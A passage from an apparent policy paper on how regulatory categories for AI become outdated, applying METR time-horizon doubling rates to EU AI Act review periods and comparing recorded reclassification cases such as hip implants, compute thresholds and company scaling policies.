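A category can also become wrong after lawmakers write it, as fixed compute thresholds have. One way to measure how quickly AI changes is to track its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks,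 were doubling every 3.6 months.

At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about ten, in a year. An earlier estimate from METR (2026), published in January, put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, which means roughly sevenfold growth in a year. The table applies both rates to some of the EU's procedures.

| Procedure | Length | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 131 days |
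|---|---|---|---|
| Period for Parliament or the Council to block a delegated act | 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Yearly review of uses in Annex III | 12 months | 10-fold | 7-fold |
| Postponement of Annex III duties | 16 months | 22-fold | 13-fold |
| First harmonised standard, from request to legal effect | 41 months | 2,700-fold | 750-fold |
| Later reviews of areas in Annex III | 48 months | 10,000-fold | 2,300-fold |

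The figures for the longest procedures are not forecasts. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on some of METR's tasks, and 10,000 times that would be about 135 years of full-time work. Researchers would struggle to measure such a task or find a person to complete it for comparison. But time horizons can change a lot even between yearly reviews. The incident records that the Commission used for its first review ended almost 12 months before publication. At the faster rate, the time horizon would have grown more than ninefold in that period.

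The growth rate appears fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size in the November estimate would put yearly growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The time horizons were less certain, and the analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the trend.

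However, a tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose more steadily with each doubling of task length, so this matters less for today's models.

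Time horizons are also weak evidence of whether a particular category is right. A CV tool can treat older applicants unfairly whether its model can work alone for ten minutes or ten days, so a category based on hiring may last much longer than one based on a model's abilities. The hiring category could still need revision if an agent took over the recruiter's whole job. Growth in time horizons matters more for compute thresholds and for the capability thresholds in scaling policies, which companies have revised much more often than the EU reviews its annexes.

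Rapid change makes an early category more likely to be wrong, but it also makes the lessons from waiting go out of date, so it doesn't clearly favour either approach. In the six-period model with a 20% chance of correction, early codification costs €36.5 million if rapid change raises the risk of error from 40% to 60%. Waiting costs less, at €33.0 million, if it still has a 25% chance of revealing the right category. If rapid change also cuts that chance to 10%, waiting costs more, at €37.6 million.

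### Comparing the recorded cases

The final table scores eight cases on the five conditions that could make a category hard to correct. For the medical devices, the column on comparison with earlier entries refers to the 510(k) route. "Unclear" means the evidence is inconclusive.

The five conditions explain only part of the delay. None of them clearly applied to soft contact lenses, and the cost of full reviews also delayed the decision on hip implants. The faster changes in the table came where lawmakers were already amending the Act or where a company could rewrite its own policy. Some of the entries may not be errors, since people disagree about whether machinery belonged in Section A and whether AI companions belong in Annex III.

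| Case | Existing products exempt | Compared with earlier entries | Sunk costs used to defend category | Standards tied to category | Copied elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal-on-metal hips | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | Approval required 22 years after the FDA made them a priority |
| Surgical mesh for prolapse | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | Moved up more than four years after the panel's advice |
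| Soft contact lenses | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Moved down after about a decade |
| Tenant screening and AI companions, not listed in Annex III | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No change; the Commission is monitoring them |
| Machinery in Annex I | Unclear | No | No | Partly | Unclear | Moved to Section B before the duties began |
| AI-generated intimate images, not originally banned | No | No | No | No | Unclear | Banned from December 2026 |
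| California's compute threshold | No | No | No | No | Partly, by New York | No change so far |
| Anthropic's threshold for AI research | No | No | No | No | Partly, by other companies | Rewritten several times in two years |
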